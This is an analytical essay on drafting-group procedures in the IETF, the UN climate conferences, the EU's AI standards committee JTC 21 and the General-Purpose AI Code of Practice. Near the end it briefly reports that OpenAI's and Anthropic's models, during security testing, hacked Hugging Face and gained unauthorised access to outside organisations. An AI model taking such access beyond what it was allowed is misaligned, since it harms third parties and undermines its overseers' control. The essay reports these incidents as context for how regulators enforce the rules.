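The best documented attempt came in a dispute over standards for video calls made directly between web browsers. The group writing the standards wanted every browser to support the same video codec, a method of compressing video. It could not choose between H.264 and VP8, largely because of patents and licensing. The chairs' slides for an earlier IETF meeting had presented RFC 3929 as a last resort.

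In November 2013 the chairs, including Hardie, first suggested an external review team. Westerlund (2013) then announced for them in *Proposed Video Selection Process* that they no longer believed the group would consent to one. They instead proposed a ranked vote, open to anyone who had attended a session or sent an email to the group's list by 20 November. The group would first have to agree by rough consensus to hold the vote.

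Some participants objected to this on principle. In *Re: Alternative decision process in RTCWeb* (2013), a former area director argued that any departure from rough consensus itself needs a high degree of consensus, and that the IETF does not have to make every decision. In the same thread, Eliot (2013) replied that working groups don't vote and that people who want to vote should go to one of the many standards bodies that do.

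An informal compromise eventually ended the dispute. *MTI Video Codec* proposed that browsers must implement both codecs. Its author had consulted representatives of the three main players, who were willing to sign on, and called the compromise barely acceptable. The IETF minutes show Adam Roach presenting the plan in November 2014, when most of the room stood to take part in the decision. Sean Turner, by then a chair, found rough consensus and asked the mailing list to confirm it. His message listed the objections from the meeting, including patents and short notice. Turner responded to the complaint about notice that the chairs had announced the topic six months earlier, and he gave the list two weeks to raise anything new. Zanaty (2014) replied in support in *Re: confirming sense of the room*.

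A compromise text that one person wrote after private consultations succeeded where a formal fallback had not. The group had refused to give up its right to judge the result, and the compromise let it keep that right. Hardie's document was still classified as "Experimental" in early 2026.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

Two UN climate conferences held a year apart come close to a natural experiment. In 2007 the parties to the UN climate convention set the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 as the deadline for a new agreement and gave the drafting to two working groups open to every party. When heads of government arrived for the final days, the groups' texts still had many bracketed passages that the parties had not agreed on.

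The Danish hosts had meanwhile shown their own draft to selected governments. It leaked on the second day, and many developing countries took it as evidence that others were preparing a deal without them. On the last night, leaders and ministers from fewer than thirty countries wrote a short accord. The group was broader than its reputation suggests and included states that spoke for small islands, Africa and the least developed countries. But US President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa struck the decisive bargain in an even smaller meeting. Obama announced the result to reporters before most delegations had seen the text.

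Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, put the accord to the plenary at about three in the morning on 19 December and suggested that delegations take an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among those that refused. Several attacked how the leaders had produced the text as strongly as they attacked its contents. Many other poor and low-lying states wanted to adopt it. After hours of argument, the plenary "took note" of the accord, which acknowledged the document without making it a decision of the conference. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with it individually.

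Mexico hosted the next conference, in Cancún in 2010. Patricia Espinosa, the foreign minister, presided and promised repeatedly that there would be no hidden text. In the second week she asked pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to consult on the hardest issues. Britain and Brazil, for example, consulted on the future of the Kyoto Protocol. The ministers were to look for possible compromises and leave the drafting to others. Espinosa kept the whole membership informed in open meetings.

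On the afternoon of Friday, 10 December, Espinosa released a text that drew on the working groups' drafts. Delegations had several hours to read it, and when they met that evening, they gave her a standing ovation. Only Bolivia objected. Its chief negotiator, Pablo Solón, argued that the pledges would allow dangerous warming and that there was no consensus without his country. Before dawn on Saturday, Espinosa replied that consensus did not give one state a veto. She said the record would show Bolivia's objection, and declared the text adopted.

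The Copenhagen and Cancún texts both contained the goal of keeping warming below two degrees, national pledges to limit emissions, and a target of 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020. A small circle had shaped each text, and each reached its final plenary in the middle of the night. Content alone therefore cannot explain why the Copenhagen plenary refused its text and the Cancún plenary applauded. The more obvious difference is what delegations knew beforehand. In Cancún they knew who was consulting whom and had followed the issues in open session, while in Copenhagen many learned of the deal from the news.

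The comparison is imperfect because circumstances had changed by Cancún. The accord was a year old, and most governments had endorsed it. Many also feared that a second failure would end the UN process, which gave them reason to accept a text they might have opposed in 2009. Espinosa also faced only one objector, while Rasmussen had faced a group, and she might not have been able to overrule six.

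Her ruling also stretched what consensus usually means in treaty forums, because Bolivia had objected as formally as it could. The climate convention's parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so she could not call a vote. Her decision resembled an IETF chair's finding that the group has heard an objection and may proceed. It worked because no other delegation supported Bolivia's challenge.

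### What separates accepted texts from rejected ones

Four conditions seem to matter, and a prior mandate is the easiest to see. The law of the sea delegates asked their chairmen to write a text, while the plenary in Copenhagen had not asked the leaders to replace the working groups' drafts. Espinosa's authority was less explicit, but she held the presidency and built on drafts from groups with a mandate. The codec compromise is a counterexample, since nobody had commissioned it. However, its readers had time to examine it, and a mandate probably matters most when members have to take part of a text on trust.

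The evidence for visible selection is thinner and rests mainly on the contrast between the ministers in Cancún, whose roles everyone knew, and the leaders in Copenhagen, whose group was fairly representative but not chosen by the plenary. IETF working groups accept proposals from teams that meet in private, and the organisation has hesitated to require more openness. In *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*, Salz, Schinazi and Bradner (2026) proposed in March requiring design teams to publish their members and contributions. By August, Salz and his co-authors (2026) had dropped that requirement from their draft, which now only treats work inside a team as a contribution to the working group, subject to the usual procedures.

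Cancún and Copenhagen also differed in how the text was circulated before the decision. Judging from these two meetings alone, the number of hours matters less than whether the text surprises delegations. Delegations in Cancún had only part of a day to read a text that covered most of climate policy, but that was probably enough because the open meetings had prepared them for it. An hour might have been enough in Copenhagen too if the accord had contained no surprises.

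The full membership's real power to reject the small group's text has the firmest support, because the IETF wrote it into its rules and the law of the sea conference used it to restrain its chairmen. Members can hold this power collectively, without each having a veto. Bolivia could not stop the Cancún text, and the United States could not stop the law of the sea convention, but in both cases the members together could have sent the text back. Members of the codec group valued this power enough to resist procedures that would have bound them to a result in advance.

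The other three conditions are inferences from a handful of cases. Copenhagen lacked all three, so we cannot tell from it which absence caused the failure. The conditions also concern whether a plenary will accept a text, not whether the hold-outs will abide by it. The law of the sea conference met all four conditions, and the United States still did not join the treaty.

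## The drafting groups for the EU AI Act standards

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told the committee that writes the EU's AI standards to set up small drafting groups to finish six late drafts. The law of the sea delegates, by contrast, had asked their own chairmen to write a text for them. The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026. Within about ten days of the instruction, several project leaders had objected in writing. The first standard to complete the whole process had not gone through the drafting groups.

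### A committee that started before the law

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act was then only a proposal. The Commission sent its standardisation request in May 2023, fourteen months before the Act was published, so the committee's experts began writing standards for requirements that legislators could still change. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final law.

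CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the standards, and the new request extended the deadline to August 2026. The Danish standards body, which provides the committee's secretary, gave EU governments these dates in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Euronews reported August 2025 as the scheduled date, so accounts of the delay differ by a few months.

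Most of the rules on high-risk AI were also due to apply in August 2026, so even a standard finished on time would have reached companies in the same month as the obligation it was supposed to explain. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on an interview study of 23 AI providers, estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to implement a single standard.

JTC 21 had to write its most important standards largely from scratch rather than adopt existing international ones. By September 2024 it had declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC because of what it saw as the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's committee newsletter (ETUC, 2024). It had also opened a separate European project on quality management. An international standard for AI management systems,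 ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission concluded that its idea of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's.

### How each side explained the delay

According to the Danish slides, the work was delayed because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, the committee needed time to reach consensus among many interests, and many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, also cited the standards organisations' limited resources and a timeline that had been tight from the start. In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the longer schedule would help ensure consensus.

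The Commission put more weight on the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It had also criticised the number of planned standards, which *Making digital regulation work* put at about 35. At the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December newsletter (ETUC, 2025).

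The two accounts can be reconciled. The committee had plenty of participants, and about 200 people registered for the Copenhagen plenary. But a drafter needs to understand AI, the legal requirements and the conventions of standards writing, and few people know all three. If a shortage of such people was slowing the work, it made sense to give the drafting to those most capable of it. Small groups were less suited to making the standards fit together, because somebody still had to compare the texts. JTC 21 gave that job to a separate "technical coherence forum", which looked for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across the projects.

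### What the technical boards decided

The boards met jointly from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes to the usual procedure.

The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finalise six of the most delayed drafts. The boards' statement refers to one group, while ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers to several. Each finished draft would then go to the responsible working group "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. This wording let the working group comment but, unlike the usual procedure, did not clearly require its agreement.

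The boards also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. JTC 21 would leave the enquiry comments for the next edition, which it would start preparing as soon as it had published the first. A committee could already skip the vote if it accepted no technical changes. The boards made this the plan in advance, so they decided before anyone had read the comments that the committee would not act on them in the first edition.

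The boards went this far because they were short of time. Only 63 weeks remained between their meeting and the end of 2026, and the fixed steps of the usual procedure take 43. That would have left about 20 weeks to finish a draft, get it through the Commission's assessment and resolve every comment from the enquiry. The working group responsible for the standards on bias and datasets did not expect even a working draft of either before December. Dropping the formal vote cut the fixed steps to 25 weeks and removed the round of comment resolution that would have preceded the vote.

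CEN-CENELEC argued that the process would stay open because every national member and stakeholder could still take part in the enquiry. People who already knew the texts would do the technical work of consolidating them in the drafting group. CEN-CENELEC called the measures temporary and said it had consulted its institutional partners and the bodies that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standardisation.

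There is a good practical case for this. The high-risk rules would bind companies whether or not the standards existed, and a company without a standard must work out for itself how to show that it complies. An imperfect first edition would give it something to follow, and JTC 21 could soon improve it. But a company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity even where the standard is weak. If the enquiry revealed that a test missed a serious fault, regulators might have to accept that test until the next edition.

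### The project leaders' letter

On 23 October, MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported a letter in which the leaders of several of the standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus-building process. They objected to handing the late drafts to handpicked experts, and argued that this broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

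CEN and CENELEC responded the same day. According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), they called the departure from the usual process exceptional and necessary for timely delivery. In their own statement, they listed consensus among the principles they were still trying to respect and did not concede that they had given it up.

Under the rules, the project leaders seem to have had a stronger case against the drafting group than against the missing formal vote. The regulations already allowed a committee to publish without that vote in some circumstances. But the working group is supposed to agree on the draft first, and a drafting group that finalises the text and sends it over "for information" comes close to replacing that agreement.

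The two measures also reinforced each other. Working-group members would have had less power to change a text before the enquiry, and national bodies could not have counted on changing it afterwards. The members as a whole could still have rejected the standard, but a body with one serious technical objection would have had to accept the entire text or vote against it. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported that drafters inside the committee expected the streamlined process to seriously harm standardisation.

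The critics got at least a partial response. ETUC reported in November that the committee's chair had prepared an implementation plan with the project leaders and the convenors who run the working groups, and that the plan took the experts' concerns into account.

### Which drafts the boards meant

CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in their statement, nor did ETUC in its account of the decision. CMS wrote that the fast-tracked work concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The trustworthiness standard had two parts at the time, so those subjects account for four of the six drafts.

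The other two are uncertain. The quality management draft was almost certainly not among the six, because its working group agreed on the text on 14 October, the first day of the boards' meeting, and CEN-CENELEC announced in the same statement that the draft would soon go to enquiry. The conformity assessment draft, which covers how to check that an AI system meets the Act's requirements, is plausible. JTC 21 relaunched the draft's editorial team that autumn. The risk management and cybersecurity drafts are also possible, although both were further along. The risk management group was already resolving comments on individual clauses, and the cybersecurity group had sent its draft to the Commission for a preview.

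Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because JTC 21's projects are confidential while work is under way. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is about transparency in this process.

### How the groups worked in practice

The working groups seem to have kept more control than the October decision allowed. At the Copenhagen plenary, the committee's leaders presented a new calendar with strict time limits on resolving comments. By December, JTC 21 was launching internal ballots on both trustworthiness drafts before their enquiries, which gave the committee another chance to object.

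ETUC (2026), the next edition of the newsletter, describes how the review worked. In December an editor circulated a revised version of each trustworthiness draft with answers to the experts' comments. Experts who disagreed with an answer could file a "reconsideration request" asking the working group to look at the point again. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the deadline was 4 January, and the group reviewed the requests on 7 and 9 January. For the draft on accuracy and robustness, the deadline was 27 January, and the group reviewed the requests on 28 and 30 January. ETUC called each resulting draft the "final Working Group version".

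Participants at a three-day workshop in Delft in early January reviewed the two drafts, one on bias and one on datasets, in depth. The experts were still making adjustments in February.

In these accounts, an editor or a few drafters prepare the text and the working group meets to settle the points still in dispute. This gives the working group a larger role than the boards announced, which was to give final comments on a text finalised by a small group. The arrangement probably reflects the chair's implementation plan. The accounts show that other experts could reopen disputed points before the enquiry, but a small group may still have written much of the December revisions, so the boards' idea may have had some effect.

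Any gain in speed is also hard to attribute to the drafting groups. ETUC said the work had accelerated significantly by February. But the trustworthiness reviews were quick at least partly because the requests had a firm deadline and the meetings followed within days. A full working group can set firm deadlines and meet that quickly without handing its text to anyone else.

### The standard that failed its enquiry

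The working group had agreed unanimously on the draft of the quality management standard, but the draft failed at the public enquiry, which ran until 22 January 2026. It met neither of CEN's criteria, since too few national members voted in favour and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments.

Individual experts reached the unanimous agreement, but the national bodies cast the enquiry votes, and they consult many people at home who take no part in the drafting. The subject may have made approval harder. The finished standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, and in January the committee had not completed its separate standards on these. The national bodies therefore had to judge the framework before they could see all the standards meant to fit into it.

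The October measures may even have encouraged some of them to vote no. A national body can usually vote yes at the enquiry and expect the committee to deal with its comments before the formal vote. If a positive result meant immediate publication, a body that wanted changes in the first edition had a reason to withhold approval. ETUC did not report the members' reasons, so this is a guess.

The failure led to a fairly quick revision. The project editor prepared proposed answers to every comment, and the working group scheduled a London meeting for 2 to 6 March to examine requests for reconsideration. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That was less than fourteen weeks after the London meeting, although the editing, translation and ballot at this stage normally take eighteen.

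This time the members approved the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning and pushed for clear consumer protection requirements. The standard took legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

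Exactly a year had passed since the working group's unanimous agreement. The working group finished the draft before the drafting groups existed, so the drafting groups deserve neither credit for this standard nor blame for its failed enquiry. The shortcut did not apply either, because the enquiry vote was negative. But the case is relevant to the argument over the shortcut, because if a few more members had voted yes, the boards' plan would probably have sent a text with 1,288 comments straight to publication. Instead, the experts had to answer those comments first, which took about five months from the close of the enquiry to the formal vote.

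### What happened to the other drafts

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed all the other main drafts as still under development in July 2026.

| Draft | Plan or position in late 2025 | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Working group to finish the draft by mid-December | German public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
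| Trustworthiness (prEN 18229) | Two parts, with enquiries planned for January and February 2026 | Three parts, all under development in July 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Working draft expected around the end of the year | Under development in July 2026 |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Working draft expected around the end of the year | Under development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Redrafting after the Commission's review | Under development in July 2026 |
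| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry planned by February 2026 | Under development in July 2026 |

The working group on risk management completed its draft in December 2025, after reviewing more than 400 reconsideration requests. To save time, it had set aside earlier contributions for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in a separate project in 2026. The draft then went to the Commission, along with a revised scope that still needed approval. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page on the draft by the German standards body DIN, gives the dates of the public enquiry in Germany, which opened nine months after the working group finished drafting.

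The Commission's review may account for part of that gap. At Copenhagen, its representatives confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before its enquiry to check whether it could later support a presumption of conformity. This order makes sense if a successful enquiry leads straight to publication, because the committee could not correct a legal defect afterwards. But it also means that a finished draft can wait for months.

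The Commission's review can create a lot of work, as it did for the cybersecurity standard. By November 2025, the working group had checked its draft against the other projects and shared it with the Commission. The Commission identified a series of improvements the draft needed before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, hoping to have a new version before Christmas and to resolve the comments on it by the end of January. The standard was still under development in July. More efficient drafting would not have removed this obstacle, because the text had to satisfy the Commission as well as the experts.

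The first part of the trustworthiness standard originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, each of the first three topics had its own part. The Luxembourg list had no general standard on accuracy and robustness, although it covered only the committee's major projects. Splitting a standard can let a divided committee approve one part while members still argue about another, but it also creates more documents to assess, translate and vote on.

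Work on bias and datasets, two of the subjects CMS linked to the fast track, moved slowly despite the extra attention. In December the dataset drafters were still asking for more contributions. The revised plan was to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026. Even if the Commission had approved them that day, the 25 weeks of editing, translation and enquiry would have lasted until early December 2026.

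These dates make it hard to defend the package as a success by its own goals. It may still have helped, because the same drafts might have taken even longer without it. Nobody outside the committee can say exactly how much each drafting group contributed, and there is no comparable set of AI drafts on record that was written without such groups.

### The postponed deadlines

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed changing the law's timetable so that providers would have to follow the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and other support were in place. ETUC said in its newsletter that it expected no significant effect on the committee's work.

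Legislators eventually chose fixed dates. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Mondaq reported that it began to apply on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for most high-risk systems. The agreed text circulated by the Council of the EU (2026) lists delays in preparing standards among the reasons for the change.

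The rules for AI in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety legislation apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months.

The original argument for urgency had a gap from the start, and the amendment weakened it further. The boards were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, but the high-risk rules were due to apply in August. The package could therefore have shortened, but not prevented, the period in which companies faced the law without standards. Once legislators moved the date, there would be no such period, at least for standards ready by late 2027. The project leaders could fairly argue that the boards had departed from the normal process to meet a deadline that turned out to be movable.

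But the boards could not have relied on the postponement in October 2025. CMS still saw no firm sign of a broad delay a month later. The Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to fix the problems in JTC 21 and was not planning to write common specifications itself. The postponement also happened because the standards were late, so it is weak evidence that the lateness did no harm.

The December 2027 compliance deadline also leaves little room. If the risk management enquiry opened across Europe when it did in Germany, its twelve weeks ended in early December 2026. The quality management standard took almost nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, companies would receive the risk management standard around September 2027, about three months before they had to comply. They may need six to twelve months to put a single standard into practice. The standard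 could arrive considerably earlier if the enquiry vote is positive and the committee then skips the formal vote, so the argument over skipping it is likely to resume once the enquiry result is known.

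## Text written by appointed experts and adopted by a public authority

A public authority can appoint experts to write a text, invite everyone else to comment, and adopt the result itself. This avoids the risk of rejection that the quality management draft faced at its enquiry, where national standards bodies had a vote. The EU chose this method for frontier AI. Thirteen experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

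### The case for and against appointed writers

Appointed writers can work faster because they don't have to persuade a plenary before they finish. When two groups send incompatible comments, the writers can follow one, while a consensus body would keep looking for wording that suits both.

The authority can also appoint experts who do not work for the companies that the text will govern, whereas companies supply many of the experts on standards committees. A single institution is responsible for the result, so parliaments and journalists know whom to question if the text is late or weak.

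One objection to this method is that nobody affected by the text can vote it down, so participants have to rely on the writers to take their comments seriously. Another is that the writers depend on the authority that appointed them and will judge their work, so a company or foreign government that wants a weaker text can direct all its lobbying at that authority instead of winning over dozens of national bodies. The companies the text is written for may also refuse to sign it if it is voluntary.

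### How the AI Office organised the work

The AI Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, ran the process. It opened a call for participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants included model providers, companies that build products on the models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. The AI Office called this assembly a plenary, but the assembly lacked a plenary's usual powers to issue the mandate and reject the text.

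The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. The chosen experts led four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing systemic risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on governance inside the companies.

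Participants commented on each draft in working group meetings and in writing. They could question the chairs, who also polled them during the meetings. The chairs counted 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They also met representatives of the European Parliament and national government representatives on the EU's AI Board.

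The schedule left little time to use all this material. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out three weeks later. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet dealt with them.

The AI Office also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first for 23 October, before the chairs had published any draft. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised the plenary high-level minutes, so a civil society group could learn roughly what the providers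 had discussed, but not which company had asked for what.

The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry only in the last round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). This difference in access weakens the claim that the method keeps regulated companies at a distance, though it had a practical reason, because the providers knew most about how their models are tested. The successive drafts are better evidence of the providers' influence than the difference in access is.

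### What changed between the drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), had 22 measures, many of them outlines followed by open questions to the participants. The second draft had 21 commitments and added possible performance indicators, such as providers giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The third draft, of March 2025, cut the commitments to 18 and dropped the indicators. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The final text, which the Commission published on 10 July, has ten commitments in its chapter on safety and security, the only chapter specific to the most advanced models.

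Protection for whistleblowers became weaker. In the first two drafts, companies promised to set up reporting channels and protect the people who used them, although the second draft limited this to companies with more than 50 employees. In the third, companies promised only not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final text mentions non-retaliation only as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because the EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act.

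The chairs also changed which risks companies had to assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considered the safeguards "considerably diluted" between the first draft and the third, partly because the third covered fewer risks. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI Act MEP negotiators* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

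Under the final text, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they draw up their own list of further risks. This partly meets the politicians' objection, but each company decides which of those further risks to include.

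Other provisions became stricter. In the second draft, providers had to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The final text requires a first report within two days of the provider learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death.

### Testing by outsiders before release

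Soder and Oueslati's *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result and considerable freedom in choosing the tests. Providers replied that few organisations could do this work, and that a duty to involve them could become a requirement to get permission before every release.

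The commitment took four forms:

| Text | What the provider would do before release | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" | None stated |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Have outsiders assess a risk if the provider could not show that the model added nothing to it, or lacked the expertise to judge | No qualified assessor found after a good-faith effort |
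| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model | The model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final text, July 2025 | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | The model is as safe as an accepted one, or an early search finds no evaluator |

The first draft stated a broad duty but left difficult questions unresolved. The chairs asked participants when outside testing would be appropriate, when it might be counterproductive, and who should count as a suitable evaluator.

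The second draft largely favoured providers on these questions. It required an outside assessment only if the provider could not offer enough evidence that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. Providers could disagree with an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office. The chairs explained that some participants had wanted stricter rules while others had wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, and that providers in particular feared it would become a system of prior approval in practice.

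The third draft then reversed the default, making outside assessment the rule unless the model qualified for an exemption. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because it made it harder for providers to excuse themselves. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies still found the provisions on external risk assessment "burdensome". Soder and Oueslati wanted the chairs to go further and exempt only providers that could not find a qualified assessor after searching for four weeks.

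The final text still required outside testing by default but defined the exemptions more precisely. To claim that a new model is as safe as an accepted one, a provider must compare it with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the code's full risk process, and the provider must know enough about its design and safeguards.

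The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, it must have no known difference likely to make it materially more dangerous. A small variant of an existing model could pass, but a company's most capable new model usually could not, because it would score higher on the benchmarks.

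The search exemption is close to what Soder and Oueslati proposed. In the final text, one example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody can still release the model, but must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Two features of the final text address providers' fear of needing prior approval. Outsiders test the model, but the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the first draft, providers would have sent their safety reports to the AI Office before making the decisions the reports concerned. The final text allows them to send the report when they release the model, or up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith.

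The chairs made concessions to the providers on this commitment in the second draft, then reversed much of this in the third, although industry was still objecting. Industry capture is therefore too simple an explanation of the commitment's history. The final version is stricter than the second draft but leaves more to the company's discretion than the wording of the first draft implied. A consensus body would have had trouble making the same reversal, because the providers could have sustained their opposition.

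### Who signed and who refused

The plenary did not vote on the final text. The Commission and the AI Board assessed it and confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

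By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories besides xAI. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers. The code can therefore leave out important models even though it covers most Western frontier developers.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies signing the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses gives up those advantages, but Meta's refusal shows that the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

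Meta refused to sign the code, but unlike a state that stays out of a treaty, it must still follow the AI Act and find its own way to demonstrate compliance. A hold-out therefore cannot block the text or escape the obligations behind it. This is probably the method's greatest strength, and it comes more from the legislation than from the way the experts drafted the code.

Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently.

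### Correcting the text

The European Commission has said it cannot amend the code, although a single authority could in theory correct a mistake quickly. A member of the European Parliament had pointed out that the AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy use, while the code seems to exempt them in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate.

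In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman announced an inquiry into the complaint. The Ombudswoman asked the Commission why it could not assess individual parts of the code and how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU.

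The Commission's answer weakens the argument that this method makes someone clearly responsible for the text. Independent experts wrote it, so the Commission can attribute the wording to them, but they have no authority to enforce or interpret it. The AI Office can encourage updates, but under the third draft an update would have bound only the signatories who also signed the update.

### The code since enforcement began

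The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the dialogues as the first choice and the formal powers as a fallback.

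Officials had already started to rely on companies' signatures. AI Office director Lucilla Sioli referred to Anthropic's signature at a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 while discussing her office's dealings with the company over its Mythos model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Two incidents in July were an early test of the new powers. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

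In October, the AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It did so on the advice of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had convened. Bengio sits on the panel, so the AI Office can draw on someone who helped write the code. But this also means a small circle of appointed experts influences both the text and its enforcement.

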